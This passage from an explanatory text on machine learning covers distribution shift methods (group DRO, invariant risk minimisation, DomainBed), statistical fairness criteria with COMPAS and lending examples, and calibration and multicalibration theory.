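If the minimised worst-case average loss is 0.15, the average loss is at most 0.15 under every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ contains. Suppose it contains every distribution in which no kind of case is more than twice as common as before. A rule with a 20 per cent error rate then has a worst-case error rate of 40 per cent, because all the cases it gets wrong could become twice as common. The worst-case error rate is likewise double the original for every rule with an error rate below one half, so with zero-one loss, minimising the worst case picks the same rule as plain ERM. Large, general sets also include implausible distributions, and preparing for them may reduce accuracy.

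Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a narrower set, consisting of all mixtures of groups that the engineer has named. A mixture's average loss cannot exceed that of its worst group, so the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(h_\theta(x),y)]$$

They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with plain ERM classified 97.3 per cent of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

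Switching the objective from ERM to group DRO did not by itself improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. With standard settings, both methods had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1 per cent. Both networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly. If the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is close to zero in every group, so training has almost no room to reduce the worst-group loss. Group DRO worked well only with much stronger regularisation, meaning penalties on large weights or stopping training early, which kept the network from fitting every example.

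| Waterbirds, after tuning | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling each group equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Simply sampling the groups equally gives most of the improvement, though on a language task that method did slightly worse than plain ERM. These are measured accuracies, not guarantees. Even for one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with 56 examples leaves a margin of 16 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

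For the bank, the groups could be years. Suppose its model has a true error rate of 8 per cent in a year with 5 per cent unemployment and 14 per cent in a mild recession with 8 per cent unemployment. In any mixture of those two populations, the error rate is at most 14 per cent. But no mixture has 12 per cent unemployment, so the bank still cannot guarantee the condition it set for recessions. Adding a group for severe recessions would help only if the bank had records from one.

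### Training for a stable link

Another approach is to look for relationships that stay the same everywhere. Suppose the bank lends in several regions, and the link between debt and default is the same in all of them. Applicants who come through a broker, however, default more often than others in the north but less often in the south. A rule that uses broker status would need to weight it differently in each region, which suggests that it may be unreliable in a new region.

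Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) builds this idea into extended ERM. It learns a representation $\Phi$ of the features and a final classifier $\beta$ that uses it, and requires the same $\beta$ to be the best choice in every training environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta \in \arg\min_{\beta'} R^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e$$

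This is hard to solve for a neural network, so in practice engineers replace the constraint with a penalty.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses this objective with unlimited data from each environment. In its linear model, IRM finds the ideal rule, which uses only stable features, if there are more environments than unstable features. With ten regions, the bank could therefore handle up to nine unstable features. If there are ten or more, IRM's solution uses some of them, and a rule that uses *only* unstable features can have a lower training risk than the ideal rule. A photograph may have far more unstable features than there are environments available for training.

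The result for non-linear models is worse. There is a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalised objective and nearly matches the ideal rule on the training environments, but behaves like one trained by plain ERM in sufficiently different environments. If the unstable links reverse in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. This proves that the objective does not rule out such a predictor, though gradient descent will not necessarily find it.

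Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, even on very simple problems, the practical form of IRM can miss a stable relationship and do worse than plain ERM. They also found that its results are very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

In ColoredMNIST, a standard test with coloured handwritten digits, colour matches the label in most training images but usually contradicts it in the test images. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), plain ERM classified 21.1 per cent of the test images correctly and IRM 21.5 per cent, while random guessing would get 50. The paper's proposed method reached 59.9 per cent. On a version of the test where all methods score much higher, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that IRM leads plain ERM by three points with 500 training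 images and by one point with 2,000.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a method in which the engineer states the assumptions in a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may change. The method then searches for the classifier with the best worst-case performance under that diagram. The diagram makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but someone still has to know the correct diagram.

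### How well do the specialised methods work?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares plain ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. They gave each method the same network, the same budget for choosing settings and the same variations of the training images. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

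Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that plain ERM averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy. The best specialised method reached 67.2 per cent, IRM 66.0 and group DRO 65.5. No method beat plain ERM's average by more than one point, however they chose the settings. Their plain ERM also beat earlier published results for specialised methods. They suspect that this was mainly due to a larger network, strong variation of the training images and careful tuning. They add that their result does not refute the earlier work, because some competing methods might overtake plain ERM with similar techniques.

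On ColoredMNIST, the results depended heavily on how the settings were chosen. IRM and plain ERM both scored about 52 per cent when settings were chosen on the training domains. Choosing them on the test domain raised IRM to 70.2 per cent and plain ERM to 58.5. IRM could therefore help, but only for someone who already had labelled data from the new conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method, including plain ERM, assumes some kind of stability that cannot be tested.

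Later methods have done somewhat better. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) names two, SWAD and MIRO, that set the best results on DomainBed. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), all but one of the methods tested on Office-Home, a DomainBed dataset, beat plain ERM by more than the variation between random seeds. The gains were smaller on the larger DomainNet.

A more serious criticism is that these benchmarks may contain the wrong shifts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network learned to detect the tube instead. This shortcut raises accuracy in hospitals with the same practice, but it fails for patients who have not yet been diagnosed, and they are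 the ones who need the test.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts. When a benchmark meets these conditions, models with higher accuracy on familiar data no longer tend to have higher accuracy on new data. In most of the leading datasets they audited, the two still rise together, which suggests that those datasets do not penalise shortcuts. Plain ERM's good results on them are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in cases like the chest tube.

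On datasets where relying on shortcuts does hurt performance, specialised methods can beat plain ERM by a wide margin. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over plain ERM of 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, using a small amount of unlabelled data from the new conditions. On ColoredMNIST the gain was 6.6 points, and some older adaptation methods did worse than plain ERM. The right choice of method therefore depends on the shift, as the theory predicts.

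The bank could estimate its performance in a new region by leaving out one region at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend choosing the settings of regularised ERM this way. Turning the estimate into a guarantee requires treating the regions as independent draws from a larger population of regions, so the sample size is the number of regions. With ten regions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 39 percentage points, even for a rule fixed in advance. Reducing the margin to five points takes 600 regions, however many borrowers each one has, and the guarantee still covers only average performance across regions.

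### Does more varied data solve the problem?

Many engineers now rely on large pretrained models instead of special training objectives. If the training data include almost every condition the model will meet, few conditions will be new to it. Larger models also seem to help. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. Making the Qwen3 model ten times larger lowered the loss by only 0.014 nats on familiar experiments, but by 0.104 nats on experiments held out of training. The gains from fine-tuning carried over less well to the held-out experiments. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on familiar experiments, but only three did on the held-out ones.

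Pretrained models can also supply knowledge that a small dataset lacks. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) built training sets that misrepresent the population, then used information extracted from a language model to correct the classifiers trained on them. The correction recovered 84 per cent of the lost performance in predicting income, but only 7 per cent in predicting heart failure.

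*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence about why large datasets help. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, is unusually good at recognising sketches and paintings, but its training data also contain millions of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered these images out and trained new copies of CLIP on datasets of equal size.

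| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by sketches, paintings and similar | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP's robustness came mostly from training data that already included the supposedly new domain. When artwork was left out of training, accuracy on artwork fell by more than half. The relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more data of the same kind did not reduce it. More natural images helped a little, because models trained on them needed fewer sketches and paintings to reach a given accuracy.

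This is evidence for the optimistic position on variety and against it on size. Varied data help largely by bringing shifted conditions into the training distribution, which is a good solution for conditions someone can collect but gives no guarantee for the others. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) found that many changes in a simulation's starting state did little harm, while changes in the scale of its dynamics caused some of the largest increases in relative error. Larger or pretrained models often improved more on familiar conditions than on shifted ones.

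For lending, the closest recent evidence comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models pretrained on many tables of data. Performance fell moderately under a label shift in HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. It fell more when the models predicted lead exposure in children from different economic backgrounds, and hardly at all when they predicted voting across regions. Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A pure label shift changes how common each outcome is but not the features within each outcome, so it leaves ROC-AUC unchanged. Unless the fall in HELOC was sampling noise, something besides the default rate must also have changed in the data. ROC-AUC would also not have reflected the bank's doubled default rate among approved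 applicants.

A bank that buys a pretrained model usually cannot inspect the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. If a model predicts defaults in the last recession well, its training data may have included those defaults, so the bank cannot tell whether the model would do as well in the next recession.

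## Which kinds of fairness does training produce, and which must be imposed?

The bank can measure how its model treats groups A and B because both are already among its applicants, whereas it can't yet observe how the model performs in a future recession. Whether the model is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Plain ERM tends to satisfy one common definition, but it usually violates two others when the groups repay at different rates.

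### Three definitions, one scoring model

Among the applicants from the previous section, 90 per cent of those with a debt share under 30 per cent repay, and 30 per cent of the rest do. The model gives these two sets of applicants scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the bank approves everyone who scores 0.9. Suppose groups A and B each make up half of all applicants and the same repayment rates hold in both, but three-quarters of A have a debt share under 30 per cent and only a quarter of B do. Then 75 per cent of A and 45 per cent of B repay.

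Independence, or demographic parity, requires scores to be unrelated to group membership. Separation, or equalised odds, requires scores to be unrelated to group membership among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency requires outcomes to be unrelated to group membership among people with the same score.

| Criterion | What the bank compares | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Share approved | 75% | 25% | No |
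| Separation | Share of repayers approved | 90% | 50% | No |
| Separation | Share of defaulters approved | 30% | 4.5% | No |
| Sufficiency | Share who repay among those scoring 0.9 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Share who repay among those scoring 0.3 | 30% | 30% | Yes |

Calibration within groups is slightly stricter than sufficiency, because the repayment rate in each group must also equal the score. If 80 per cent of the people scoring 0.9 in each group repaid, the score would satisfy sufficiency but would not be calibrated.

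Neither property makes a score good. The bank could ignore debts and give everyone in group A a score of 0.75 and everyone in group B a score of 0.45. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of one half, the bank would refuse everyone in group B.

### Why plain ERM tends towards calibration

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a score with low excess risk must be nearly calibrated in every large group. Their calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual repayment rate among people with the same score and group. Their sufficiency gap is the average distance between that rate and the rate among everyone with the same score. For a score $f$,

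$$\max\{\mathrm{cal}(f),\,\mathrm{suf}(f)\} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{R(f)-R^*}{\kappa}}$$

Here $R^*$ is the risk of the best score that uses both the features and the group, and $\kappa$ depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared loss. Within a group $g$ that makes up a share $P(g)$ of the population, the limit is $2\sqrt{(R(f)-R^*)/(\kappa P(g))}$.

With squared loss and an excess risk of 0.0025, both gaps are at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 overall. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the limit is about 0.32. This guarantee is weak because it would allow scores of 0.9 for people who repay only 58 per cent of the time.

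The theorem holds because excess risk under squared loss is the average squared distance between the score and the best possible score. If that distance is usually small, it is also small on average among people who share a score and a group, and the best scores for those people average out to their actual repayment rate. This argument alone limits the overall calibration gap to 0.05 in the example, so the constant 4 is larger than necessary. But the square root is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which the excess risk shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the sample grows, but the gaps shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

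More data does not always make the excess risk small, because $R^*$ is the risk of a score that may use group membership, and the model may lack that information. Suppose that two groups are equally common among applicants with a given debt share, and that 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second repay. A model with no information about group membership gives all these applicants a score of 0.6, which is 20 percentage points too low for the first group and 20 too high for the second, however many records the bank collects.

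In practice, nobody knows the excess risk, because nobody knows $R^*$. The theorem therefore explains why trained scores are often calibrated, but it cannot prove that a particular score is calibrated. A bank that needs to know the size of the gaps has to measure them on held-out records that include each person's group.

The theory is less favourable to independence and separation. Let $Q$ be the average distance between a group's repayment rate and the overall rate, which is 0.15 here. Let $C$ be the share of the variation in repayment that remains unpredictable even with all the features and the group, here 0.625. Liu and colleagues prove that

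$$\mathrm{ind}(f) \ge Q - 2\sqrt{\frac{R(f)-R^*}{\kappa}}, \qquad \mathrm{sep}(f) \ge C\,Q - 2\sqrt{\frac{R(f)-R^*}{\kappa}}$$

where the two gaps measure how far average scores differ by group, overall and among people with the same outcome. The bank's score is the best possible one, so its excess risk is zero, and its gaps must be at least 0.15 and 0.094. They are in fact exactly that large. Better training brings a model closer to these values, not to zero. The only exceptions are groups with equal repayment rates ($Q = 0$) and perfectly predictable outcomes ($C = 0$).

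Liu and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple model that outputs probabilities. They used the Adult dataset, which has 14 features for each of 48,842 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The scores were nearly calibrated by gender and by race. Leaving the group out of the features made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. As the training set grew, the sufficiency gap shrank, almost to zero for race, but the separation gap did not. Using fewer features or heavier regularisation raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap.

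The other dataset covers 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The sufficiency gap for race again fell with more data, and the separation gap settled at 0.05. For gender, the sufficiency gap stayed at about 0.03. Estimates for Broward are noisier because the dataset is about a sixth of the size. Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence of equality when a group has few people at a given score.

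### Why the criteria conflict

The Broward data became famous through COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct, and that the equal chance of reoffending that Northpointe reported made unequal error rates unavoidable.

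Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend or, at the bank, default. The precision is the share of flagged people who default, the miss rate is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of repayers whom it flags. Within any group,

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate})$$

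This follows from counting. Suppose the model has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 applicants.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Repayers flagged | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

If the bank required equal false-positive rates, either the precision or the miss rate would have to differ between groups. More data or computing power would not change this, because the identity holds for every imperfect model.

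In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates had been equal for the two groups, the false-positive rate would, by the identity, have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

Chouldechova also calculates the effect of such a gap under a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum and the two groups' false-positive rates are 30 and 7.5 per cent, people who would not reoffend serve on average 2.7 months longer in the group with the higher rate.

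### Imposing a criterion

Extended ERM can include a fairness criterion as a constraint. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) shows how to do this with ordinary training software. The method gives each constraint a weight and uses the weights to calculate a penalty for every possible decision on every training example. It then trains a classifier to minimise the total penalty. If that classifier approves too few people in B, the constraint's weight increases, so refusing someone in B carries a larger penalty in the next round. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and it has the lowest training error among the mixtures that satisfy the constraints.

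Users also choose how much inequality to allow, and the setting is easy to misread. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, in one version of this method the difference between two groups can be up to twice the value set. A bank that enters 0.05 could therefore end up with approval rates ten percentage points apart.

Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes the decisions. The best-known version comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). For each combination of group and original prediction, the bank chooses a probability of approval, and it picks the probabilities that give the fewest errors while satisfying separation. Applied to the bank's scores, with a similar calculation for independence, this gives:

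| Rule with the fewest errors | Error rate | Approved, A / B | Repayers approved, A / B | Defaulters approved, A / B | Repaid among approved, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | 75% / 25% | 90% / 50% | 30% / 4.5% | 90% / 90% |
| Independence | 30% | 75% / 75% | 90% / 83% | 30% / 68% | 90% / 50% |
| Separation | 33% | 48% / 37% | 58% / 58% | 19% / 19% | 90% / 71% |

To satisfy independence, the bank approves two-thirds of the heavily indebted applicants in B, chosen by lottery. To satisfy separation, it refuses 36 per cent of the low-debt applicants in A by lottery and approves 15 per cent of the heavily indebted ones in B. Most of the equality comes from treating A worse, since the chance of approval for someone who would repay falls from 90 to 58 per cent in A and rises only from 50 to 58 per cent in B. Better features would reduce this harm, because a model that predicted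 repayment perfectly would satisfy separation without any lotteries.

Both rules require each applicant's group as an input. If the bank may not use the group, and debt share is the only other feature, it can satisfy either criterion only by ignoring debt share too. The best rule that does so approves everyone and misclassifies 40 per cent of applicants.

The calculation also assumes that the bank knows the true repayment rates. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that fairness research commonly makes this assumption and ignores the error from estimating the rates on a finite sample.

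One criterion can hold exactly without any such estimate. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer to a neural network. It moves the scores for a whole batch of people to the nearest set of scores whose group averages differ by no more than a chosen amount. The layer is present during training, so the other layers can adapt to it. It rules out violations in every batch it processes, whereas penalties added to the loss only discourage them.

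This works for independence because the bank knows the scores and groups when it decides. It does not yet know who will repay, so no layer can ensure separation or sufficiency in the same way. The guarantee also covers only average scores, so approval rates can still differ between groups. Each person's score depends on who else is in the batch. With very small batches, an exact constraint becomes too restrictive, so Troxell and colleagues let single batches violate it and prove that the average violation falls to the chosen limit as the number of batches grows.

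### Fairness on the training data and on new data

A constraint that holds on the training records may fail on new applicants. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS data and measured the difference between the average predictions for men and women, first on the training set and then on new data. The difference was larger on new data for plain ERM and for all three methods that penalise violations of independence. For some of these methods, the increase was twice as large as for plain ERM.

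These methods may still have made the networks as fair as plain ERM would, or fairer, because a network can have a smaller gap between men and women on new data even when its training figure understates that gap. But a provider who reports the training figure will overstate the model's fairness, sometimes by more after a fairness intervention than before.

Laakom and colleagues also prove bounds on this discrepancy. The bound for independence contains the factor $1/(n_0+2) + 1/(n_1+2)$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of training examples in the two groups. With 500 examples in each group, the factor is 0.004. With 900 in one group and 100 in the other, it is 0.011, almost three times as large. The bound for separation depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as defaulters in group B, so it can be loose even when both groups are large.

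This suggested drawing half of every training batch from men and half from women. With 2,500 training examples, this remedy reduced the gap between the two groups on new data from 0.098 to 0.008 for one method and from 0.026 to 0.003 for another. For a third method, the gap fell only from about 0.14 to 0.13.

### Calibration for many groups at once

A score can be calibrated for women and for older people but badly wrong for older women. Recalibrating each group separately works poorly when groups overlap, because correcting the score for one group changes it for another. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated for every group in a large family, such as all the groups that a small decision tree can pick out.

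Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, define it through auditors, functions $c$ that take a person's features and score and return a number between −1 and 1. A score is multicalibrated to within $\gamma$ if every auditor in the family satisfies

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\right]\right| \le \gamma$$

An auditor that returns 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else checks the average error in that group. The condition is looser for small groups. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the average score in a group that forms 5 per cent of the population can be off by as much as 0.2.

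If an auditor finds a violation larger than $\gamma$, adding a suitable multiple of that auditor to the score lowers the squared loss by more than $\gamma^2$. For neural networks, the improved predictor is just the old network plus the auditor, so it is only slightly larger. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks get larger, so it can drop sharply at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss must already be multicalibrated, because otherwise a slightly larger network would have a much lower loss.

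Unlike the theorem of Liu and colleagues, this result does not require the score to be close to the best possible one. For groups that a network of $k$ nodes can recognise, a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum for its size is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, except at up to $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes. With $k = 10$, setting $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.00005 each gives $\gamma = 0.01$ and allows up to 240,000 exceptional sizes. Adding a small penalty for network size to the loss avoids these exceptions.

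Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically produces fairness. Their theorem is about the network with the lowest true risk, and gradient descent on a finite sample may find a different one. The theorem also depends on the hypothesis class. In logistic regression, the model with the lowest risk need not be calibrated even for the population as a whole, so the method could not guarantee the good results on Adult and Broward County.

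Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, found that ordinary ERM often does not produce multicalibration. They add a second round of ERM, which corrects the first model's scores with many small decision trees. Each tree has at most two levels of splits, based on the score or group membership. On census records, photographs of faces, images of skin lesions and online comments, the corrected scores matched or beat those from specialised multicalibration methods.

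Their guarantee requires loss saturation, meaning that running the correction again would lower the loss by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The multicalibration error is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, apart from rounding, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 limits the error to 0.01. This condition is more practical than low excess risk because an engineer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by running the correction twice. Jin and colleagues did this, and the condition held on every dataset. The bank may not need the correction, since they note an earlier finding that such methods make little difference on tabular data.

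Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, worked out how much data multicalibration needs. An algorithm that can examine every group in the family needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family. Large families have too many groups to examine individually, so practical algorithms use ERM to search for groups whose scores are wrong. Okoroafor's search algorithm needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples, and he proves that when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$, no algorithm using a reasonable number of such searches can succeed with substantially fewer. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formulas give 48,000 examples for examining every group and 800,000 for searching with ERM, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

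Checking someone else's score can be harder than training a good one. Okoroafor proves that for some families of groups, estimating the multicalibration error of a given score is NP-hard, even though ERM over the same family is fast. A regulator can still check a short list of groups one by one. For a large family, his method needs $2^m$ ERM searches, where $m is the number of possible values of the score$. A ten-point score needs 1,024 searches and a hundred-point score needs about $10^{30}$, so a coarser score is much easier to audit.

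### Does representative training data make a model fair?

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) call it a fallacy that training on such data makes a model fair. They argue that even in a representative training set some examples influence the result far more than others, and that some algorithms reweight examples on purpose. They think only a test of the finished model on random cases can establish whether it discriminates. They call rules that restrict the design of training sets "at best futile and at worst counterproductive", because developers may need to oversample some cases or add artificial ones.

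As in the example of the bank's eight borrowers, ERM can treat one group much worse even when the sample has the groups in the right proportion. A larger sample may not help, because the score in this section is what training would produce from unlimited, perfectly representative data, and it still violates separation. This violation comes from the loss function and the groups' different distributions of debt, and it would remain even if every training example had the same influence.

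Good data may be necessary for fairness even though it is not enough. Pfau and Jung give the example of a health dataset with far more patients of one gender, which can produce a model that works best for that gender. If group B follows a different pattern from group A and the bank has almost no records from B, no training method can learn B's pattern from those records. Testing the model would reveal the failure but could not fix it. Experiments by Laakom and colleagues also show that the mix of training examples matters, since balancing the batches was enough to cut some gaps tenfold.

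But balancing gives the smaller group more than its share of the population, so a rule that required training batches to match the population would forbid the step that helped. Nessler and colleagues are therefore right that representative data cannot guarantee fairness, but they go too far in dismissing all rules about training data. Requiring enough examples from every group is useful, and "sufficiently representative" can be read to mean this. To show that the model is fair, we still have to measure the chosen criterion on new cases.

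### Which criterion is owed?

An applicant in B who would have repaid can object that applicants like them have a 50 per cent chance of approval in B but 90 per cent in A. The bank can answer that a score of 0.9 means the same thing in both groups. Both statements are true, and further measurement cannot settle which should take priority. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

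Which fairness criterion makes sense depends on how a score is used. Chouldechova considers independence well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal acceptance rates, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. She also points out that some risk scores are used to decide who gets extra support rather than who gets a harsher penalty. In those cases, a high false-positive rate does not burden a group, because it means more of its members receive help they did not strictly need.

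The bank has some reason to prefer sufficiency, because separation would raise its error rate from 20 to 33 per cent and make it refuse many reliable borrowers at random. But plain ERM tends to produce sufficiency anyway, so a bank that adopts sufficiency as its only fairness criterion requires little beyond accurate prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard only where we would expect unconstrained learning, given enough data, to be fair.

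That expectation depends partly on why the groups differ. If lenders charged people in B higher interest for years, the extra cost could have pushed some of them into debt and default. The bank's records would contain those defaults, and a perfectly calibrated score would count them against the next applicant from B with the same debts.

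## Can training make a model's stated confidence reliable?

Anyone who acts on a stated probability depends on its calibration, even if calibration may be too weak a standard of fairness. If the bank uses its scores to decide how much to set aside for defaults, it needs a score of 0.9 to mean that about one in ten borrowers with that score will default. Training often produces a model that is close to calibrated, depending on the loss, the hypothesis class and the amount of data. A guarantee that holds for any model requires a separate step after training, using held-out records.

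### Losses that favour true probabilities

As the first section showed, the score with the lowest average squared loss for a set of applicants is the share of them who repay. Statisticians call a loss proper if the true probability minimises its expected value. Squared loss and log loss are both proper, but the absolute error $|y-v|$ of a score $v$ is not. For an applicant who repays with probability 0.9, the expected absolute error is $0.9-0.8v$, which is lowest at $v=1$. Training with absolute error would push the bank's scores towards 0 and 1.

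Minimising a proper loss produces calibrated scores if training can set every score freely. With a restricted hypothesis class it may not, even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using logistic regression with a single feature. In lending terms, half of all applicants default, and their feature values are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half repay, and their values are spread evenly between −1 and 3. So nobody below −1 repays, everybody above 1 does, and half of those in between do. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve or a constant score. On the curve with the lowest log loss, the predicted repayment probability rises from about 0.19 at −1 to about 0.81 at 1, although the actual repayment rate is one half throughout that range. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly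 calibrated, but its log loss is higher.

Here the bank could lower the loss by changing the scores afterwards, replacing everything between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, everything lower with 0 and everything higher with 1. For the usual proper losses, a score is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement rule lowers the expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version for gradual adjustments, where the correction never changes faster than the score itself. Let the gap be the most that any gradual adjustment can take off the expected squared loss. Their measure of miscalibration, smCE, is the largest average of $(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))$ over all functions $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the score. Then

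$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}$$

A model with a calibration error of 0.1 therefore always has a gap of at least 0.01, so its score can be improved by at least that much. As with multicalibration, the gap can be small even when the score is far from the best possible one.

A deep network can carry out a gradual adjustment to its stated confidence with a few extra layers, so a network that extra layers would not improve should be close to calibrated. This argument does not apply to logistic regression, which has no layers to add. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of it for training that penalises complexity. If no such adjustment raises the penalty by more than $\lambda$, the best network has a calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. They also suggest that ordinary gradient descent would find such improvements by itself, but call this step informal and speculative.

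### Overconfident networks

These results are about expected loss over the whole distribution, but training lowers the loss on a sample. A network that classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its training loss by moving the probability it gives each correct label towards 1. If it then states 99 per cent confidence on every new image but classifies only 86 per cent of them correctly, it is overconfident by 13 points, and this can't be detected from the training data.

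The history that Błasiok and colleagues recount fits this explanation. The small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, but the larger image classifiers that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017 were not. Image classifiers and language models from around 2020 onwards were again surprisingly well calibrated. The 2017 models fitted small datasets almost perfectly, while later models train on so much data that their training loss is nearly equal to their expected loss.

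An engineer can often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's log-odds by a single number, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. Dividing by 2 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.91. The network's first choice stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change.

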